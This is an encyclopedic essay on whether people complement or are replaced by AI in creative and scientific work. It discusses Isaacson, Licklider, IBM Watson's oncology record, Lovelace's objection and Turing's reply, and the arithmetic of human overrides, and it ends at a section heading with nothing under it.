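# Human–AI Complementarity and Substitution in Innovation

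## The claim that people with computers will out-create computers alone

Human–AI complementarity in innovation concerns what people add to creative and scientific work once computers can do much of it. Two inputs are complements when improving one makes the other more valuable, as a better oven does for a good baker. They are substitutes when one can replace the other. The question is whether better artificial intelligence (AI) will make inventors, scientists and artists more valuable to this work or replace them.

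A person might originate ideas that a machine cannot, catch its mistakes, or add variety to output that would otherwise be similar. They might also choose the problems, do the slow steps that hold up everything else, or decide what the work is for. There is no reason to expect all these contributions to last equally long.

In his 2014 essay *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, the American biographer Walter Isaacson described two possible futures. In one, work on neural networks leads within 20 years to machines that think like people. In the other, people and computers in partnership "will indefinitely be more creative than any computer working alone". He credited the second idea to Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing.

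Isaacson's claim has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that a person with a computer creates better work than a computer alone. Researchers can test this for a given task in a given year, but they must compare the team with the best computer available, not just the one the team uses, because Isaacson says "any" computer. The second is that this will remain true "indefinitely". A win for the partnership today supports that only if there is some reason to think the advantage will last as computers improve.

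Isaacson hedged the claim, though people who quote it tend to omit the hedge. In the essay, he called a lasting partnership "another possibility". In *The Innovators*, a history of computing first published in 2014, Isaacson (2015) wrote that "perhaps" AI may never outstrip the partnership. The standard of comparison also changes, from "more creative" in the essay to "more powerful" in the book. Isaacson (2014), in *Connecting the Humanities and the Sciences*, his Jefferson Lecture for the US National Endowment for the Humanities, gave a reason to want the claim to be true, though not evidence for it. He said humanists should root for the partnership because it keeps the humanities and the sciences connected.

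### The Ada test and the Licklider test

In the lecture and again in the book, Isaacson proposed two tests for machines. A machine passes the first, the "Ada test", if it appears to originate thoughts that go beyond what people programmed into it. The second, the "Licklider test", is whether the machine does its tasks better "completely on its own" or with people. The test is named after J.C.R. Licklider, an MIT psychologist and a founding figure of the internet.

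Whether a machine can originate ideas is a separate question from whether it works better with a human. A pocket calculator originates nothing, yet it multiplies better without human help, while a machine with many original ideas might still produce better work with an editor. The pair can also tie with the machine, since a partner who knows she has nothing to add can leave its work unchanged. The partnership view therefore means little unless the pair does strictly better than the machine alone.

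Isaacson introduced the Licklider test by supposing that a machine had already passed the Ada test and showed every mental capability of a person, including creating art, forming moral values and pursuing goals. Even then, he argued, AI would not have triumphed until it also did better alone than when working with people.

At the end of the lecture, Isaacson named creativity as the crucial thing people bring to the partnership. In the World Economic Forum's *Why innovation needs both art and science*, an article he wrote the same year, he added that an algorithm "almost by definition" cannot master thinking differently. But this answer does not fit the test, because the second hurdle assumes that a machine has already cleared the first. If people win because only people create, they would have lost their advantage by then.

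Isaacson could defend his claim in two ways. He wrote that the machine would "appear" to originate, so he could hold that it would not really do so. That may matter a great deal for what we think of the machine, but it matters much less for the output, because a new drug or proof is worth the same whatever went on inside its maker. He could also argue that people and machines would remain good at different things even when both can originate. He suggested this when he wrote of partners who play to each other's strengths, but he offered no argument that the differences would last.

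He argued mostly from history, saying that over fifty years, partnership between people and computers had been "far more fruitful" than the pursuit of machines that think alone. He pointed to graphical displays and the mouse, to Google's use of the links that millions of people make, and to a 2005 chess tournament won by two amateurs with three computers. Except for chess, these cases come from a period when no machine could attempt the whole job unaided, so partnership had little competition.

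### Licklider's interim

The tradition behind the claim starts with Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider explained symbiosis with the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He wanted people and computers to work together as closely as that.

Licklider had a practical reason. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs, and taught an assistant to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making the numbers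 comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted that clerical convenience, more than intellectual ability, had decided which problems he took on. This is a sample of one, as Licklider knew, but a machine that took over all of that 85 per cent would leave room for between six and seven times as much actual thinking in the same hours.

Licklider's division of labour follows from the diary. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare events that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, and do the "routinizable" work between decisions. Licklider also gave computers some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with a "clearly secondary status", and this part of his division has held up least well.

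Licklider did not count a tool that merely extends the arm or the eye as symbiosis, because the person supplies all the initiative. He also excluded large automated systems whose operators do only the jobs that engineers found infeasible to automate. The people who remain in such systems, he observed, are there "more to help than to be helped". A human's involvement in a process therefore does not show that the human and the machine are partners.

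Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. As early as 1951, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he imagined people working at display terminals in a vast space of information. In 1968 he demonstrated a networked computer with a graphical display and a mouse.

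The rival programme, artificial intelligence, began slightly earlier, in 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised the conference at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The conference's participants concluded that a breakthrough was about twenty years off. A passage from Isaacson's book, reproduced in the blog post *Isaacson's The Innovators (final thoughts)*, places Licklider with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wanted people and machines to work closely together, and against McCarthy and Minsky, who wanted machines that could learn on their own and replace human thinking. The journalist John Markoff's *Two computer scientists, two visions* similarly describes a split between expanding the human mind and replacing it. Isaacson calls these the "Lovelace approach" and the "Turing approach", the second after the mathematician Alan Turing, who argued that machines could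 think.

Licklider fits awkwardly into his half of this picture. Isaacson's essay, lecture and book all quote his prediction that brains and computers, tightly coupled, will think "as no human brain has ever thought". In the original, the sentence begins "The hope is that, in not too many years". A few paragraphs later, Licklider wrote that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thought it entirely possible that machines would in due course outdo the brain in most of the functions then regarded as its own. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and claimed only "a fairly long interim" for the partnership.

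Licklider gave rough dates for this interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Taken literally, the interim ends somewhere between 1975 and 2465. That range is too wide to be a forecast, but Licklider does take a definite position that the partnership will lead only for a time.

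Licklider's concession was partly tactical. He said it seemed worthwhile to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, and he wanted to get on with building things. But the remark about the ultimate paradigm was his own judgement, and he qualified his division of labour accordingly, saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads him as thinking that amplifying human intelligence might be a temporary stage before full automation, but one long enough to be worth the effort.

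The Licklider test is named after Licklider, who thought machines would probably pass it one day. Isaacson added the word "indefinitely", and Licklider cannot be cited in support of it.

### Augmentation is easier to show than synergy

Much confusion on this subject comes from comparing human–AI partnerships with the wrong alternative. Suppose a studio designs chairs and counts how many designs it sells each month. A designer working alone sells 10. Over the years the studio buys three machines, each better than the last, with the following hypothetical results.

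| | Designer alone | Machine alone | Together | Gain over the designer alone | Gain over the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 10 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Second machine | 10 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Third machine | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

*Augmentation* means that a person does better with the machine than without it. All three machines augment the designer, each more than the one before. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. Only the first two machines produce synergy. The Licklider test concerns only the last column.

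The last column also shows when the designer is a complement. Between the first machine and the second, the technology improved and her contribution rose from 9 designs to 12, so she complemented it. Between the second and the third, the technology improved again and her contribution fell to zero, so the machine had become a substitute for her. Her contribution could also be negative. If she rejected some of the third machine's good designs in favour of her own weaker ones, the pair would sell fewer than 30.

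A researcher who compared designers only with and without the software would find gains of 3, then 14, then 20. She could correctly report that the software helped designers more each year, but her comparison would not show that designers no longer improved on what the software produced alone.

Most talk of AI "helping people" compares people using AI with people working without it. Engelbart's definition is about a person's capability and does not mention what a machine could do alone. Licklider promised a partnership much more effective than "man alone". This comparison was sensible in 1960, when machines could do so little alone that a partnership that beat the unaided human had very likely beaten the machine too. Once the machine can do the whole task, an experiment also needs a group in which the machine works alone. Without that group, even a very large gain from using AI doesn't show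 whether the partnership passes the Licklider test.

### Watson and the doctors

Isaacson did have one real-world example in which someone explicitly claimed synergy. IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then put it to work with doctors on cancer treatment. John Kelly, IBM's director of research, described man and machine as "going beyond what either could do on its own", which is almost exactly the definition of synergy.

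In Isaacson's account, Watson held more than 2 million pages from medical journals and could search up to 1.5 million patient records. A doctor typed in a patient's details and got back a list of treatments, ranked by the machine's confidence in them. Doctors had resisted taking orders from a computer, so IBM's programmers made it sound humble, and one of the company's vice presidents reported that the doctors were delighted. Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, put $1 billion into a new Watson division. The witnesses were IBM executives and a cancer specialist who was part of the project, and none of them gave figures on patient outcomes.

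*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American carried, reported that a few dozen hospitals had adopted Watson for Oncology but that the system still struggled to learn the different forms of cancer. The most damaging finding was that its recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system which treatment they would prefer for each kind of patient. The system also searched the literature and displayed relevant articles beside the recommendations. STAT's reporters attended a training session on bladder cancer with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had little evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, but they had to give the system an answer anyway.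 The training did not use data on patients' outcomes.

Watson is a strange example of human–machine partnership, because a doctor in Florida or South Korea who consulted it was mostly consulting other doctors, at a fee of $200 to $1,000 per patient. At the Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in data. When reporters visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them found the attached articles reassuring, but he learned nothing new about what to do.

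Most of the published studies could not have detected synergy because they measured concordance, which is how often Watson's advice matched that of a hospital's own specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. In 1,807 cases, Watson either recommended the specialists' choice or listed it for consideration 81.5 per cent of the time. The paper's subtotals by cancer stage add up to 84 per cent, so the headline figure is slightly off. Counting only Watson's outright recommendations, over a larger set of 2,463 cases, agreement fell to 52.7 per cent. STAT found rates elsewhere ranging from about 33 per cent, at a Danish hospital that then declined to buy the system, to 96 per cent for some cancers.

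None of these percentages bears on Kelly's claim. They compare Watson alone with doctors alone and leave out doctors working with Watson, the group the claim is about. They also don't measure whether patients were treated better. Perfect agreement would mean that Watson changed nothing, and low agreement might mean that Watson was wrong, that the doctors were wrong, or that treatment differs between countries. A real test would have followed patients treated by doctors alone and by doctors with Watson, and assessed Watson's own recommendations on paper. STAT's reporters found no clinical trial of the product and no independent study of whether it worked. A former IBM health executive defended the lack of a trial by comparing it to the lack of trials for parachutes.

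The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, one of IBM's first partners, shelved its own Watson project after spending more than three years and about $60 million on it. In July 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) described documents obtained by STAT with "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". At the University of North Carolina, according to Advisory Board (2021), the oncologists had assumed Watson was "an answer machine", the engineers were dismayed by the gaps in the genetic data, and the two sides talked past each other for about a year. IBM discontinued both the oncology and the genomics products in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, found that IBM had settled for a humbler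 vision. In January 2022, the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced a deal to buy IBM's health data and analytics assets.

Isaacson's best example of a partnership outdoing both partners lacks evidence that it outdid the doctors. The example doesn't favor machines working alone either. Watson's recommendations came from the doctors who trained it, so even a good result for Watson by itself would have been largely theirs.

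## The Lovelace objection that machines cannot originate anything

People can go on improving the work of machines "indefinitely" only if they have something that better machines will still lack. The oldest candidate is the ability to originate. Isaacson took this idea from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published an English translation of a paper by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage designed the Engine but never completed it. It was a mechanical general-purpose computer that would read its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace added notes, lettered A to G, which were published with the paper as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage*.

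### What Lovelace wrote

Lovelace began Note G by warning that people tend to overrate whatever is new and remarkable, then undervalue it once they find that it falls short of their first ideas. To prevent the overrating, she wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her next sentence, which many people leave out when they quote her, says that the Engine could follow analysis (here, roughly algebra and calculus) but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its job was to help people use what they already knew.

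Whether a machine can "anticipate" truths is easier to check than whether it can "originate" anything, if anticipating means, as it seems to, getting to a truth before people do. By 2026, AI systems had done this by proving theorems that no mathematician had proved. Lovelace was writing only about the Analytical Engine, though, so she could be right about it even if the same claim is wrong about later machines. She also wrote that only building and using the Engine would settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow analysis in its whole extent.

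Lovelace's main example shows that she accepted the Engine could produce new results. She worked out how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many branches of mathematics. She took a formula that gives each number in terms of the earlier ones, broke it into simple arithmetic and arranged the steps in a loop, so twenty-five operation cards were enough for the whole sequence. If the Engine ran for long enough, it would print numbers that nobody had ever calculated. Lovelace still denied that it originated anything, so she probably meant that the method came from people.

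Lovelace thought a machine could do a great deal by following orders. In Note A, she wrote that the Engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could work on. At the end of Note F, she suggested that people could invent arbitrary formulas and have the Engine produce numbers that no one would otherwise have thought to calculate, but she doubted that the results would be more than a "philosophical amusement".

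Menabrea opened the *Sketch* by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed rules, and a part that needs reasoning. Lovelace left the reasoning to people, but she thought the Engine would help them with it indirectly. To put mathematics on cards, somebody has to take it apart and rearrange it, and she expected this to show the subject in a new light. This complementarity is unusual because people learn from having to instruct the machine rather than from its output. The benefit shrinks as machines need less instruction, and a mathematician who can simply ask for a proof gets almost none of it.

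### Obedience, surprise and credit

Later writers have drawn three claims from Lovelace's remark: that a machine does only what people tell it to do, that it never produces anything people did not expect, and that the creativity in whatever it produces belongs to the people who made the machine. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) reads Lovelace as making the third claim. On this view, critics may admire a machine's output but should attribute the creativity to the machine's creator.

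The claim that machines can only follow orders comes partly from a misquotation. Lovelace wrote that the Engine can do whatever people know how to order it to do, which by itself describes an ability, not a limit. In May 1951 Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge professor of mathematical physics, told BBC radio listeners that her words still applied, and quoted them as "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reproduces the line from the BBC's transcript. Hartree's version adds the word "only" and makes her description of one engine sound like a law about all machines. It does not grossly distort her view, since the sentences before and after the one he misquoted do set limits.

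Hartree had reason to want such a law because newspapers were calling computers "electronic brains" and he was anxious to correct them. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes a dispute between Hartree and Alan Turing that ran from 1946 to 1951. Turing stressed that computers might outperform people intellectually, even at things people considered distinctively human, and Hartree used Lovelace's notes to play this down.

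A program's output can surprise other people even when the program does exactly what its programmer told it to do and the credit for it is the programmer's. Turing (1950) gave an example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one.

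### Turing's reply

Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed what is now called the Turing test, devotes a section to "Lady Lovelace's Objection". It starts from a 1949 book by Hartree, who quoted Lovelace but added that engineers might one day build equipment that could "think for itself", perhaps by giving it something like a conditioned reflex from which it could learn. The machines of Hartree's day did not seem to have this ability.

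Turing agreed with Hartree and went further. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with the right program, enough storage and enough speed it could imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can think for itself, a large and fast enough Engine could have done so too. Lovelace had no evidence to suggest this, but it might still have been true. The question is then whether any digital computer can think for itself, which the argument leaves open.

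Turing next took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He first answered that there is nothing new under the sun, and asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted, or from following well-known general principles. This reply makes the objection harder to state, because a definition of "new" strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude most scientists, but it doesn't show that machines originate anything.

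Turing thought it fairer to ask whether a machine can take people by surprise. He said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment.

Turing expected a critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". The book is a poor example for his case, because when a book surprises its readers, they credit the idea to its author, not to the book. The critic can accept everything Turing says here and still give the programmer the credit.

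In his best argument, Turing suggested that people deny machines can surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. They therefore see no merit in working the consequences out. But the consequences of a few simple rules can take centuries to find, and mathematicians win prizes for finding them. This weakens Lovelace's contrast between following analysis and anticipating truths, since a machine that follows analysis far enough will arrive at truths that people have not reached.

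### Did Turing answer a different question?

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, thinks Turing was wrong to treat Lovelace's objection as a claim about surprise. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021), she points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise. A person can originate something without surprising anyone, as unrecognised artists do. It is also possible to surprise people without originating anything, for example by following instructions for startling an audience to the letter. Turing's own surprises were trivial, in her view, because they came from the limits of what a person can store and calculate. She contrasts them with encounters that make people question their understanding of themselves or the world.

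Lovelace had written that the machine could not anticipate truths, whereas Turing asked whether people could anticipate what the machine would do. These are different questions, since people cannot predict the output of a random number generator even though the generator cannot anticipate anything.

In a 1951 broadcast, which Delacroix quotes, Turing said that if a program did "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. The word "interesting" rules out random numbers, which are also unanticipated, and Turing may have chosen it for that reason. But he did not explain what makes a result interesting, and most of the disagreement is about that.

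Earlier critics were harsher. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci rejected Turing's reply that machines can surprise us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers do things their programmers did not intend because programmers are careless or not clever enough, or because hardware fails, and that none of this amounts to originating anything.

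The encyclopedia entry defends Turing by arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the situation. If this is what originating means, Turing's test already checks for it. The entry leaves open whether a computer could do the same. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now routinely produce new and suitable sentences, so anyone who still denies that machines originate needs a more demanding definition.

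Delacroix argues that a person who originates something must have "creative" autonomy, the ability to question rules and change them. Mastering long division gives a pupil only "operational" autonomy. The person's work must also prompt a new practice that others take up. *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, a short companion piece, applies this account to an unexpected move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Delacroix calls the move "generative" because it forced experts to rethink the game, but she denies that it was original because finding it took only operational autonomy.

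Delacroix may be right that AlphaGo had no urge to challenge convention. The distinction between generative and original work matters less for the partnership view, which is about whose work is better. A generative move wins games and changes how experts play whether or not it is original in her sense. Her requirement that the work have a future does involve people, but as an audience that takes up the work without necessarily helping to make it.

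### What training changes

Turing gave a different answer near the end of his 1950 paper, where he discussed machines that learn. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to write a program that imitated an adult mind. He suggested that it might be quicker to write a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then teach it.

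Turing suggested that a machine could be taught with signals for reward and punishment. It would become more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward, and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment. He taught one such machine a few things, though by methods he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to hold, as Lovelace did, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

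Modern AI systems are child machines in roughly this sense. A neural network is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network to predict text, engineers start with random weights and give it a passage without the next word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual measure of its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word, so a probability of 10 per cent gives an error of about 2.30. The training program then works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The correct word might now get 12 per cent, for an error of about 2.12. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training often resemble Turing's rewards, since they adjust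 the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Lovelace knew what each of her twenty-five cards did and why it was there. Engineers who train a network understand the training procedure just as well, but they do not write the weights and cannot read most of them as steps in a method. They can order the network to get better at prediction without knowing how to do what it will learn.

A computer that learns is still following instructions, as Turing recognised. He called it an apparent paradox that a learning machine changes its rules while its most basic rules, including those that govern how it learns, stay the same. The claim that computers only follow instructions is true in the sense that a network only does the arithmetic people instructed it to do. But Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" suggests that people must know how to do a task before a network can do it, which is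 false.

Trained networks do produce unexpected results, so the claim that machines never surprise us is false. Training does not refute the claim that people deserve the credit for what machines produce, because that claim is about who should be praised. But it makes the credit harder to divide, since engineers built the training program and millions of other people wrote the text it used.

People still raise versions of the objection, often while thinking of machines that follow written rules rather than machines that learn from data. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) calls it a myth that language models cannot write creatively because they always predict the most probable word. Programs usually pick the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Even the most probable next word adds to a new text if nobody has written the preceding passage before. Social scientists disagree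 about whether AI can do qualitative analysis, the interpretation of material such as interviews. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) sorts their arguments under the headings Turing used in 1950 and finds a version of Lovelace's objection, that machines merely parrot what people tell them.

### Turning the objection into a test

Bringsjord and his colleagues complained that Turing's test rewards tricksters, because a programmer can pass it by fooling the judges. *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on the AI-sceptical site Mind Matters, sums up the complaint by saying that a machine which sounds human may show only "superior cunning in the creators". Bringsjord's group proposed the Lovelace test instead. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fault does not count, and if neither its designer nor anyone else with the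 designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

"Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test" (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) named its test after Ada Lovelace on the ground that she thought computers should be believed to have minds only if they originate things. Her passage on originating is about what the Analytical Engine would be useful for, and it doesn't mention minds.

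In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) reported the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designer cannot explain. According to this objection, anyone with the resources to build a machine could, given enough time, explain its output. Even a learning machine would fail, because its designer could work out what data must have led to the output.

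Whether a language model passes the Lovelace test depends on what counts as explaining its output. If tracing the calculation is enough, the model fails, because its engineers can rerun the calculation and trace every number. If the engineers must explain in terms a person can follow why the model chose a particular plot for a story, they usually cannot, and the model passes. The first standard might fail people too, since a complete account of the brain would presumably explain a novelist's plot as well.

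Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, does not depend on whether anyone can explain the machine's output. A human evaluator names a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. A referee who knows the field rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets the constraints. The work need not be beautiful, or better than an unskilled amateur could manage. Riedl's example was a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

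The test also yields a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time the machine succeeds, stopping at the first failure. The score is the average number of constraints at first failure, so failures at 4, 6 and 11 constraints give a score of 7. Riedl described this as the average number of challenges passed, which is slightly wrong, because a machine that first fails at the fourth challenge has passed three. The test has no pass mark, so it can rank machines but cannot certify one as creative.

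According to Riedl, no story generator could pass the test in 2014, because most needed people to describe the world of the story in advance. Current language models can write the story about the talking cat in seconds from a request in plain English. That is a great advance, but it isn't clear that it answers Lovelace's objection, because the evaluator thought of the cat. The test measures how well a machine carries out an order, and Lovelace had already granted that a machine can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

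Riedl's test also takes a great deal of human work and cannot be automated, according to *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey. Replacing human evaluators with software has worked poorly so far. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human ratings of short stories with automatic measures and with the judgements of language models. The automatic measures had almost no correlation with human ratings of any of the eleven qualities assessed. The language models gave higher scores to their own kind of writing and did not match people's more subjective scores.

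*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) tests whether people can tell AI images from human pictures, not whether machines can originate anything. In the experiment, 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science tried to identify images made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in five pairs and three single images. In some conditions they did no better than chance. They also rated how much they liked four pictures, and gave the AI images about the same ratings as the human ones.

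This is good evidence that people cannot always recognise machine art, but the machine did not work alone. Gajewska took images that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and people had written the prompts, including one for a melancholy puppy drinking coffee in the style of Edward Hopper. One of the two AI pictures in the rating task, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, is by the American artist Jason Allen, who used an image generator and by his own account tried hundreds of prompts. Gajewska also describes an earlier experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, in which readers could not reliably tell its poems from human ones when a person had picked the best of several attempts. Studies like these may attribute to machines work that people and machines did together.

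Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity works within an existing set of rules, as when a poet writes a new sonnet. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when poets gave up rhyme and metre. Boden held that AI can model all three, in some cases with impressive results.

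Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, also separated four questions that Lovelace's remark conflates: whether computing can help explain human creativity, whether a computer could appear creative, whether it could appear to recognise creativity, and whether it could really be creative. The first three are scientific, and she answered yes to each. The fourth is philosophical, and a person can answer yes to the first three without answering yes to it.

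Boden counts recombining as a kind of creativity, so the complaint that AI "only recombines" is that machines lack the other kinds. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) provides some evidence for a version of this complaint. It reports that, by default, the apparent creativity of image generators comes largely from recombining concepts and styles in their training data. Getting them further from their usual output generally takes careful prompting.

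### What origination implies for partnership

The argument for partnership is that new work needs an original idea, machines cannot have one, and so a person must supply it. If the premises were true, the argument would support even Isaacson's "indefinitely", because it rests on what machines are, not on how good they currently are. But "machines cannot originate" can mean several things, and each meaning leaves people with a different job.

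| What "machines cannot originate" might mean | Is it true of trained networks? | What it would require of people |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do a task only if people know how to do it | No | Work out every method |
| A machine does nothing until people build it and set it going | Yes, so far | Build it and give it an aim, perhaps only once |
| A machine never produces anything people did not expect | No | Supply every unexpected idea |
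| The credit for a machine's work belongs to its makers | Perhaps | Nothing, once they have made it |

The versions of the Lovelace objection that would leave people much to do are false, and those that may be true require very little of them. Someone who types one sentence and comes back a week later to a finished invention has started the machine and may deserve some credit, but she has not been its partner in any sense that Licklider would have recognised. If defenders of partnership count her as a partner anyway, then no machine ever works "completely on its own", and the partnership view is true by definition, whatever machines can do.

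Even if machines did need people to work out every method, they might not need many people. Max Newman, a mathematician who spoke in the same 1951 radio series as Hartree, said that computers were powerful because they could do "a big job from a few instructions". Lovelace's twenty-five cards would be enough to compute every Bernoulli number. Better machines would make each good method more valuable, so the people who devised methods would be complements to the machines. But a society could need far fewer of them than it has scientists today.

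A more modest position is that machines combine and explore while people keep the job of changing the rules. The evidence on image generators partly fits this view, but it describes current systems, and engineers are already working on the gap. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* surveys several methods, including one that uses a second AI model to steer an image generator away from conventional results, which is part of what a person does through careful prompting. Since engineers can reduce people's advantage in this way, it is a poor basis for claiming that people will keep this role indefinitely.

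Even a machine that can originate ideas in every sense that affects the work might do better with a human partner, provided the person sometimes succeeds where the machine fails. Suppose a project needs one good idea, which the machine finds 90 per cent of the time and a person working alone finds 50 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 5 per cent of projects (0.1 × 0.5), so the pair succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the person succeeds only on projects where the machine would have succeeded anyway, the pair still succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the person's wages and delays make the pair worse than the machine alone.

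## When a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

The pair in that example reaches 95 per cent only if it can tell which partner has found the good idea and uses that idea. If the machine finds it but the person overrules the machine in favour of her own idea, the project fails just as it would have without the machine.

### Corrections and spoiled answers

Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 80 correctly. She is right on 4 of the 10 questions the machine misses and wrong on 14 of the 90 it gets right.

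An adviser who always knew which of the two to believe would keep the machine's 90 right answers and add the 4 that only the person got right, for a score of 94. Researchers call this perfect routing. Choosing between the two answers cannot do better, because both are wrong on the other 6 questions.

No such adviser exists, so usually the person sees the machine's answers and decides when to override them. If she corrects 3 of its mistakes and spoils 2 of its right answers, the pair scores 91 and beats both partners. If she corrects 3 and spoils 5, the pair scores 88, which is 2 points below the machine alone. The pair's score is the machine's score plus her corrections minus the answers she spoils, so she helps only when she corrects more than she spoils.

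On 18 of the 100 questions, exactly one of the two is right, and on 14 of those it is the machine. Someone who settled these 18 by tossing a coin would on average correct 2 of the machine's errors and replace 7 of its correct answers with wrong ones, for a score of 85. To beat the machine, the person has to recognize the few questions where she is right and it is wrong. This is hard because feeling sure of her own answer is weak evidence that she is right, since she probably felt sure of many of the 14 she got wrong as well.

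Now suppose the machine improves to 99 per cent accuracy and the person stays the same. Out of 1,000 questions, the machine misses 10, and if she is still right on 4 in 10 of its misses, perfect routing gives 994 correct answers. She still gets only 800 right on her own, so she is wrong on 194 questions that the machine gets right. Her answer should now be chosen in 4 of 198 disagreements, or about 1 in 50, down from more than 1 in 5.

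In the good case above, she made three-quarters of the possible corrections and spoiled one-seventh of the right answers she disagreed with. If she does the same with the better machine, she corrects 3 answers and spoils about 28. The pair then gets 96.5 per cent, 2.5 points less than the better machine alone, although the same habits added a point with the weaker machine.

The room for improvement shrinks in this way because the questions have right answers and the score cannot exceed 100 per cent. An invention has no maximum quality, so a machine that designs better engines than any engineer may still leave a great deal to improve, and this arithmetic does not rule that out. A person still helps only if her changes improve the design more than they damage it.

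### Seven studies of doctors

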